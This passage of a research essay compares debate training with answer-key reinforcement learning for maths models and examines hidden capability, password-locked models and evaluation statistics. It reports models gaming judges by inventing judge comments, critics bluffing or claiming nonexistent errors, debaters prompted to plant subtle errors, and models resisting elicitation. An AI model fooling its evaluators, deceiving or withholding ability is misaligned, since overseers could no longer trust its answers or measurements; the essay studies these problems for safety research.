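Treating repeated attempts at a question as separate questions can make the interval too narrow. With eight attempts at each of 1,000 questions, entering all 8,000 results into the formula might give an interval of ±0.95 points for a single score. But if the model always solves some questions and always fails the others, the extra attempts add no information and the correct interval is still ±2.7 points. Real cases lie somewhere in between. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

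Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they made this error by counting several attempts at one question as independent. Their stated 99.87% probability that debate training beats the baseline without a critic is therefore too high. This can be fixed by averaging the attempts at each question, then comparing the two models question by question.

None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Two runs with the same settings can produce models of different accuracy, and testing both on more questions doesn't remove this variation. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs but had only one RLVR run. They expected RLVR to vary less because its rewards don't depend on a judge's votes, but they couldn't measure its variation with a single run. The RLVR ceiling used to calculate their 2.6-point gap therefore has an unknown margin of error from training.

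### Choosing the checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training, and often report the score of the best one. This inflates the result, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose a model's true score has levelled off at 74% and researchers test 20 checkpoints, each with an independent error of about 1 point. The highest score will be near 76% on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions and so share much of their error.

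Peak selection doesn't change the gap if it raises both methods' scores equally. But a run that stays near its peak for a long time has more chances of a lucky score than a run that peaks briefly and declines. The DeepMind debate runs stayed near their peak and the runs without a critic declined, so peak selection may have favoured debate a little. Kenton and colleagues limited the problem by averaging over neighbouring checkpoints, but they used the same validation results to choose the peak and measure its accuracy. Choosing the peak on the development set and measuring its accuracy on the test set removes the bias.

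Peak accuracy is also a poor fit for a safety case because finding the peak requires an answer key, which the company lacks. The debate-trained model should therefore be the checkpoint that the company would deploy, such as the last one. The stronger methods can use the answer key to pick their best checkpoint, since their purpose is to show how much the model can do.

Choosing the best of the stronger methods by their test scores also inflates the gap. If four methods are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1 point, the highest score and the gap will both be about a point too high on average. Researchers can again avoid this by picking the best method on the development set and then measuring it once on the test set.

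## What do fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling, scaffolding and more reinforcement learning each extract?

How much of a gap could be unused ability depends on whether each method's improvement comes from the model or from something outside it, such as a teacher's solutions, an answer key or a calculator.

### Fine-tuning

What a model can learn from fine-tuning depends on who wrote the example solutions. Solutions from a stronger model or a mathematician may use methods that the model never had. If the model wrote the solutions itself and the answer key was used only to separate right from wrong, they contain nothing that the model couldn't already produce.

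In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models, which have been trained only to predict text, on their own attempts at maths problems. They sampled 20 attempts at each problem and kept 50 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Training then made the choices from correct attempts more likely and those from wrong attempts less likely, but only at points where the model had been unsure what to write next.

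On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two versions of the same model that other groups had trained with RLVR scored 65.6% and 73.2%. The fine-tuning cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the RLVR runs.

When Akgül and colleagues trained a smaller model only to imitate its correct attempts, its score rose from 29.8% to 39.8%. Training that also used the wrong attempts raised the score to 50.2%, so an evaluator who tried only imitation would have missed about half of the improvement.

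Training on a teacher's solutions as well can improve a model more than reinforcement learning alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked 20 problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems, then with reinforcement learning, and did three such rounds. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. With ordinary RLVR, it fell by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions also demonstrated habits the model may already have had, such as checking its work and trying several approaches, so the improvement probably reflects both teaching and elicitation.

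### Best-of-n sampling

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model is right one time in five (p = 0.2), the chance that at least one of ten attempts (n = 10) is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

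Best-of-n sampling has to submit one of the ten answers, though, so it reaches 89% only if the selector picks a right answer whenever there is one. A selector that picks at random is right 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

A flawed selector can make extra attempts harmful. Suppose that 20% of the attempts are right, and 5% are wrong but so persuasive that a weak judge prefers them to any right answer. The judge rates the other 75% below a right answer. The submitted answer is right only if the sample contains at least one right answer and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability

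0.95ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ.

With ten attempts, the success rate is 54%, not 89%. It peaks at 56% with seven attempts. With 100 attempts, the sample almost always contains a persuasive wrong answer, so the success rate falls below 1%.

The formula also applies to one question at a time, not to an average score. If a model scores 20% because it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, repeated sampling adds nothing. Real test sets fall between this case and one where every question has the same p. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter base model that solved 64.5% of MATH-500 per attempt. If every question had p = 0.645, the model would solve practically all of them within 16 attempts, but it solved 90.8% with 16 attempts and 96.2% with 256.

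Those figures assume a perfect selector, and selecting without an answer key does much worse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling, a relative of best-of-n that repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns higher probability. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 71.1% of MATH-500 per attempt. Power sampling scored 73.5%, while a perfect selector choosing among eight attempts would have scored 81.6%. On harder problems, power sampling brought no consistent improvement.

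In best-of-n sampling, the model writes every answer submitted, but the selection method also adds information. Using an answer key to pick the one right answer out of 256 rules out the other 255, which the model may be unable to do on its own.

### Scaffolding

Scaffolds range from a single word to a full set of tools. Zhang and colleagues forced a base model to begin every response with "Alright" on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR, which raised accuracy to 19.3%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a response can bring a base model close to its RL-trained counterpart.

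"Alright" contains no mathematics, so the extra 3.2 points must come from abilities the base model already had. But the researchers knew which word to try because the RLVR-trained model habitually began its responses with it. Without that model, they would have had to search for the cue.

Tools differ from the other methods because part of any improvement from a tool comes from the tool itself. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that tools and further reinforcement learning both improved already fine-tuned models.

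*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* makes a similar distinction for prompts. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. Many scaffolds, such as a prompt that lists common mistakes in geometry proofs, fall between these two cases.

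### More reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the model usually makes a group of attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In GRPO, the most common algorithm, the weight given to attempt i is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more probable. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO with this reward can therefore reinforce only solutions the model sometimes finds by itself.

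The improvements can still be large. Zhang and colleagues' RLVR run raised their 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 84.4%. Some of the improvement in such runs comes from presentation. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, which suggests that some responses marked wrong had the correct answer in the wrong place.

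The gain from a longer run is hard to predict, so an evaluator who stops at an apparent plateau may set the ceiling too low. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, Chen and colleagues' model improved only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two harder benchmarks. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that had apparently reached a plateau, where restarting with a constant learning rate for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Those scores used lenient grading, which should have removed most effects of formatting.

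Reinforcement learning can also teach when the reward is more informative. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the base model produced the target text about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success was rewarded, but rewarding partial progress raised the success rate to nearly 50%. Like a teacher's feedback, rewards for partial progress show which steps lead to the target.

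### Does RLVR teach new reasoning?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. This measure is called pass@k. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. Chen and colleagues later found the same crossing:

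| Problems solved at least once | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, after RLVR | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, after RLVR | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

If RLVR had taught the model to solve many new problems, we would expect the trained model to stay ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model is an upper bound on what current RLVR achieves. They thought fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

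An obvious objection is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this measure, the RLVR-trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

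That result relies on a much smaller model to check the reasoning, although Wen and colleagues confirmed the model's reliability with manual checks. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five of six hard AIME problems. This is good evidence that the base model was often doing more than guessing, but about thirty problems are too few to rule out that guessing explains a difference of a few points. Guessing also can't easily explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

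Chen and colleagues think that RLVR does both at once. A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts is almost certain to be solved within 256, since 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

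They then changed the training to concentrate on problems that the model never solved in eight attempts, with a reward that makes wrong attempts less likely even when all eight fail. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

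The 2026 findings on the other side have similar limits. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the base model could solve all 29 problems that RLVR had fixed when given 64 attempts at each. But these were grade-school problems, where one would expect few surprises. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RLVR raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. That is fair for the 94.5% it could already solve, but the extra 2.4 points would count as evidence of new ability under Yue and colleagues' test.

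Akgül and colleagues compared an RLVR-trained model with its base model token by token. They found that the two prefer different next tokens at only 1–4% of positions, and that the trained model's choice is nearly always among the base model's top five. Replacing the base model's choice with the trained model's at those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This has to happen when neither model's output involves randomness, because replacing every token on which they differ recreates the trained model's answer.

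Zhang and colleagues' version is more informative, because the base model still sampled at random everywhere else. Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the RLVR improvement on AIME. Accuracy was 18.4% with those tokens and 14.7% when the base model's own top choice filled the same positions, so it mattered that the choices came from the trained model. The responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. Even if each was a plausible choice for the base model, it may have been unlikely to make enough of them in one response.

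Old and new abilities are especially hard to tell apart when solutions are long. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the proof with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, and even 256 attempts have only a 0.4% chance of success. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

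Controlled experiments suggest that RLVR is better at this sort of improvement than at discovering new strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. The better approach depends on the puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models taught both approaches learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models taught only one levelled off at 50–60% and never discovered the other. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

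The evidence on combining known skills is mixed. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target learned to build types of expression they hadn't seen in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

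Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it can do every step but can't put them together, it needs training in combining them. If it can't do some of the steps, it has to learn them first. This seems right to me as a reading of the experiments above, since most of them differ in these respects.

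### What each view implies for the gap

If Yue and colleagues are right, a gap measured against RLVR consists of ability that the starting model already had, though that may mean only that it succeeded once in 256 attempts. A proposer that seldom finds a solution isn't withholding it in the debates where it doesn't find it. If Wen and colleagues are right, part of the gap may be reasoning that the starting model couldn't produce at all, so even less of the gap would be hidden ability.

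The dispute matters less for measuring foregone reward. If the RLVR-trained model would win more often as the proposer, the debate-trained proposer was missing reward, whether RLVR drew out an existing skill or taught a new one.

Researchers can look for hidden ability in a debate-trained model by retesting it on the questions it failed but the RLVR-trained model solved. Suppose there are 63 of these questions, and the debate-trained model gets 256 attempts at each. It might solve 40 in more than a tenth of its attempts, 15 only once or twice, and 8 never. The 40 are clearly within its ability, although it may have failed some of them in the original test through bad luck. The 8 are the best candidates for questions that require something RLVR taught.

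The starting weights should get the same 256 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can erase rare solutions that repeated sampling could have found. Debate training might do this too, so the starting weights may produce solutions that the debate-trained model no longer can.

### How would anyone know that a method reached the ceiling?

One way to measure how much a method extracts is to test it on models whose best performance researchers know because they hid the ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models in 2024 and used the score with the password as the best performance. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information.

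Code critiques were the exception. The models had to explain why a program was wrong, which is close to what a critic does in a debate. Fine-tuning on reference critiques improved the models' critiques but never brought them to the ceiling, however many examples the researchers used. Fine-tuning on critiques from the unlocked model brought them very close, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate the form of the reference critiques well. Evaluators of a debate-trained critic would have the same problem, because they don't have a full-strength copy of the critic to write the examples.

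Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance if the model started from good enough attempts.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added a harder lock based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal signals. Combinations of methods still worked quite well against this lock on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, the researchers' summary lists only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse requests as successful against it. Prompting and activation steering both failed.

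Even the successful results may overstate how well these methods work. A commenter who apparently worked on the 2024 models wrote under the announcement of *The Elicitation Game* that its password locks looked much weaker than the 2024 ones, which had withstood example-based prompts and a basic jailbreak on mathematics. In April 2026, researchers reported that some models trained to resist reinforcement learning continued to score low.

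These experiments suggest a way to write down what a gap can show. Let E be the hidden ability that a method brings out, M the hidden ability that it misses, and T whatever it teaches or supplies, all in percentage points. Then

hidden ability = E + M

measured gap = E + T.

The gap is guaranteed to be a lower bound on hidden ability only if fine-tuning taught the model nothing new (T = 0). For example, a gap of 6 points could consist of 2 points that fine-tuning brought out and 4 that it taught. If fine-tuning brought out all the hidden ability, that ability is 2 points, a third of the measured gap.

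A gap of zero means that E and T are both zero, but it doesn't limit M. Someone who tried only prompting on the harder programming models in *The Elicitation Game* would have found little or no gap, even though the researchers had put the hidden ability there themselves.

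## How close has debate training come to training on correct answers?

Kenton and colleagues' DeepMind experiments on competition mathematics provide the most direct comparison so far. In them, debate training peaked 2.6 percentage points below RLVR. A smaller project on easier problems also found debate somewhat below RLVR, but it used only one random seed.

### Three ways to train the same model

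Every DeepMind run started from one model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller, publicly available Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private collection that resembles the AIME. Kenton and colleagues trained on a random half of them and measured accuracy on the other half:

| Training | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
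|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Judge's votes on the solution | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Only the RLVR arm used the answer key for training. The other two arms used it only to measure accuracy, because the experiment was meant to resemble work that nobody can grade automatically. Kenton and colleagues expect AI companies to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, and the weaker judge in this experiment represents those current models.

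Debate training had to improve two kinds of turn at once. For each problem, the training system picked one turn at random and played the debate once up to that point. If it picked the critique, it sampled several critiques of the same solution, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and used only those critiques in the update. Because the critic learned from comparisons between critiques of the same solution, drawing an easy opponent could not make a poor critique look good.

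### 45% or three quarters?

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and RLVR. It recovered 76% if the gap is measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%. The 45% figure measures what the critic added and excludes what the model gained from the judge alone.

The 76% is roughly debate's share of RLVR's total improvement, since the starting model scored only slightly below the judge. If we treat those two scores as equal, RLVR improved the model by 10.6 points. Judge-only training achieved 5.9 of those points and adding the critic achieved another 2.1, so debate missed the other 2.6. The true share is a little higher because the model started a little below the judge. If it started at 65.7%, for example, the share would be 78%.

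The three-quarters figure is the better guide to how close debate came to training on correct answers, but it overstates the critic's contribution, because judge-only training achieved 56% of RLVR's improvement. Some of the early improvement may also have come from learning to put the final answer in a box rather than from better mathematics, since all three arms penalised solutions that didn't do this.

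The debate-trained model got about 25 problems in 100 wrong at its peak, compared with about 23 for the RLVR-trained model. Whether 11% more errors is acceptable depends on what the answers are for.

### After the peak

In judge-only training, the proposer learned to include invented comments from the judge or the critic in its solutions, like those in the secretary problem. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the proposer must have found ways of writing that made the judge check less.

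Accuracy fell as this happened. With a critic in the debate, the judge's verdicts kept about the same reliability for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge. The critic's better objections pointed out steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

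Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2.1 points at the peak, and I think they are right. A company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it will probably train for too long. A debate-trained model taken from late in the run should still be about 2.6 points below RLVR. A judge-only model would be 4.7 points below RLVR at its peak and further below after that.

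The experiments with a smaller training set suggest why judge-only training fails so easily. When the training set was cut to a fifth of the problems, RLVR lost much of its reward on unseen problems, while judge-only training lost less. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only a few. If so, even a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on nearly all the others.

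### How firm is the 2.6-point gap?

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.5 points for debate and 0.7 for RLVR. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.9 points, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 4.4 points. But the published intervals are too narrow because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. If the standard errors are 40% too small, which is the low end of what Messing found for typical evaluations, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 5.6 points and includes zero. The same correction would make debate's 2.1-point lead over judge-only training uncertain too.

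Training also varies from run to run, and there was only one RLVR run. Its reward on the training problems began to fall about 40% of the way through, although its accuracy on the held-out problems had apparently levelled off before that. RLVR optimises the training reward directly, so that reward shouldn't fall, and the settings may not have been ideal. A better RLVR run might reach higher accuracy and make the gap larger.

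The debate score, by contrast, may understate what debate training can achieve. The 74.7% is an average over four runs with different settings: three limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, and one used a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues pooled the runs because they reached similar peaks. The settings were reasonable, but further tuning might raise the score.

Longer debate training with the same settings would probably not have closed the gap. Debate was slower because of its lower learning rate and the proposer's smaller share of each batch, but accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run, roughly when the proposer stopped improving in the cross-play matches. Kenton and colleagues also saw no clear cycling, in which debaters keep changing strategy without getting better overall. In the cross-play matches, debaters only faced opponents from within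 5% of the run on either side, so the matches are weak evidence about strategies that the debaters never tried.

Different settings might raise the plateau. The proposer and critic share one set of weights, so training one role may interfere with the other. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate levels off below RLVR, and list this among their main open questions. Possible reasons include debaters that hold back and a judge that can't recognise good work.

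The result also depends on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic fool the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapse. With a 150-word limit, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy held up. The limit applies only to the text the judge sees, so the critic can reason privately at any length. But it may not have room to explain a subtle error, and the proposer then isn't penalized for it. A protocol that let the critic say more without letting it fool the judge might therefore recover some of the missing points.

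### Weaker judges and longer debates

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself may need little help from the debaters. Kenton and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the weakened judge, which had little room to reason. They compared giving it a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer.

The weaker judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest with a rebuttal, next longest with only a critique, and shortest with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Debate with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. This is a good result for debate, especially since adding a third turn leaves only about a third of each batch to train the opening solutions. However, preliminary runs with the full-strength judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

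The weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but with a rebuttal its reliability declined at about the same rate as the full-strength judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's reliability declines may affect the final accuracy more than how reliable it is at the start. A more accurate judge may end up teaching the proposer the wrong thing if the proposer soon learns to fool it, while a judge that is often wrong but hard to fool gives a usable signal, though a slow one.

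The transcripts look much worse than the scores. Almost all of the critic's valid objections to solutions were about copying mistakes, and most of its other objections were bluffs. Once the proposer could reply, it learned to write rebuttals in capitals and to accuse the critic. The opening answers improved even though the arguments that followed got worse.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind defend this by pointing out that only the opening answer is used in deployment, so they mostly do not care what the critic does as long as it makes the opening answers better. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible regardless of the truth, and they would accept a critic that lies. But they concede that their critic fell short of this ideal. Although it tried to point out specific mistakes, many of its attacks were superficial, such as insisting in bold capitals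 that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

That defence works for a training method we judge by its answers, but less well for the safety case AISI outlined, where debates continue in deployment and the critic has to catch whatever the proposer gets wrong.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues prompted the debaters to be dishonest. They told the proposer to solve the problem privately, then plant a subtle error, such as a wrong sign, that would change the final answer. They told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The judge kept its usual prompt.

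At first the proposer followed the instruction to give wrong answers, sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In the judge-only runs with the weakened judge, undoing the instruction took about 20% of the training steps. The proposer then learned to fool the judge, as it had without the prompt, but more slowly. In debate, its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak and did not then decline rapidly.

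The critic did not become honest in the same way. When both debaters had dishonest prompts and the judge was weakened, the proposer's accuracy again peaked at roughly the usual level, but the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting those claims. This is probably because of the rewards. A critic earns nothing by defending a wrong solution, so training should discourage that half of the instruction. But attacking a correct solution is rewarded whenever the judge accepts the attack, so the rewards do not discourage the other half.

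In these runs, the proposer's peak accuracy stayed roughly the same even when the critic was told to deceive. The small 2.6-point gap in the proposer's accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the critic is working as intended.

### A critic trained with the answer key

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs, so Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on its own with the answer key. That critic learned to label solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge, so the difficulty was in getting the judge's verdicts to match the critic's labels.

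Convincing the judge was harder here in one respect than in an ordinary debate, where the critic always argues that the solution is wrong. In this task, the critic also had to persuade the judge to accept correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues warn against directly comparing the reward curves for labelling and convincing, because the tasks are different. Neither curve gives a single number for the critic comparable to the proposer's 2.6 points.

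Another problem with the rules of the DeepMind debates is that the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. So even when the critic finds a mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem to know who should win. Debate was attractive partly because checking a single disputed step should be much easier than solving the whole problem, and these rules remove some of that advantage. If the judge ruled on the reasoning instead, the critic might be able to use more of what it knows.

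### Cheaper alternatives to a trained critic

Debate training needs a second role, more steps and more complicated software. Kenton and colleagues tried several simpler methods to see whether any would get as close to RLVR as debate does.

In the first setup, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The proposer learned to fool the judge faster than in ordinary judge-only training, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as a series of short numbered steps, which was supposed to make checking easier. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The researchers speculate that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

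Kenton and colleagues also tried debates that could end in a draw, and debates against a ready-made critic that didn't learn. Both did about as well as judge-only training or worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

That conclusion is less secure than the main results because it comes from preliminary runs. It is also in tension with *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which simulated debate training by sampling many outputs and keeping the winners. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that work, adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. The two projects used different methods, and it isn't yet clear which result will hold up.

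### A second experiment, on easier problems

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at about the same time. Both debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The four arms were judge-only training, RLVR, debate with a single critique, and debate in which the critique was followed by a rebuttal and a closing statement by the critic.

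Accuracy on held-out problems rose with all four training methods. Both kinds of debate ended with accuracy between that of judge-only training and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' starting model, the four accuracy curves ran close together. This was probably because the new judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

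In the longer debates, the small judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. In many debates it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the proposer's solution in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Surprisingly, the proposer kept improving. This can happen because training compares the proposer's attempts at each problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts only 15% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer loses most debates and the reward is noisy, but correct attempts still earn more on average. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would disappear and the proposer would stop learning.

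Kenton and colleagues criticise the choice of MATH because they think the Qwen model had largely mastered it before training began, both as a solver and as a critic. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weak. This matters for the gap because a model that already knows how to solve a problem but runs out of tokens can improve by writing more concisely, so some of the gains in every arm may come from fitting solutions into the limit. DeepMind's problems left more room to improve at the mathematics itself.

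Wells and colleagues presented their results as early signs of promise and didn't claim that one method had beaten another. They ran one seed per arm, and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for judge-only training, which may have favoured debate. They also hadn't yet run controls, such as a critic that doesn't learn, to show which parts of the debate mattered.

In both experiments, debate ranked between judge-only training and RLVR. DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for most of the run with short critiques, while the Llama judge deteriorated quickly under critics that always had the last word. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats judge exploitation as an open problem for debate training. The DeepMind results don't change that, since DeepMind needed a word limit to avoid exploitation.

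Other training experiments are of little use for measuring how close debate training comes to RLVR. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned each debater a side on multiple-choice questions about long texts, so half the time it had to argue for a wrong answer. Training made the judge more accurate, but the debaters didn't choose their answers, so they have no accuracy of their own to compare with that of an RLVR-trained model.

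Prover-estimator debate, the protocol AISI had in mind in its safety case sketch, has also had a discouraging result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play this kind of game. The agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator, which acts as the critic by assigning probabilities to claims, or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may fail to find the right equilibria even when a game has them. DeepMind's simpler protocol has weaker theoretical backing but has trained better so far.

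### The comparison nobody has made

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling and scaffolding on a debate-trained model to measure how much better it could do. DeepMind and Wells et al. both trained separate copies of a starting model, so they compared training methods and did not measure how much capability a trained debater had left unused.

Several projects come close. Gould and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, but as a substitute for debate training rather than a test of its results. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model to work out the correct final answer from pairs of its own conflicting solutions. This prepares the model for discussions with other models, but it doesn't have to persuade a judge or win a debate. DeepMind's critic, which had access to the answer key, is the closest example for critics, though it too started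 from the initial model.

The missing test could have either of two results, and the existing scores are consistent with both. A debate-trained model might improve from 74.7% to 77% after a little fine-tuning, which would suggest that it already had the ability but wasn't using it. Or it might need as much RLVR as the starting model did, in which case debate training probably never taught it those skills.

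RLVR is also the only stronger method in DeepMind's comparison, but the elicitation gap is measured against the best score that any method can reach. A Python interpreter or a vote over sixteen attempts might raise the starting model's score above 77.3%, which would make the gap larger than 2.6 points. The published figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum for this model and these problems, subject to sampling error. DeepMind already has the weights and the answer key, so training its final debate checkpoint further on correct answers would be a first step that needs few new resources.

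## What happens when debaters are optimised by best-of-n sampling?

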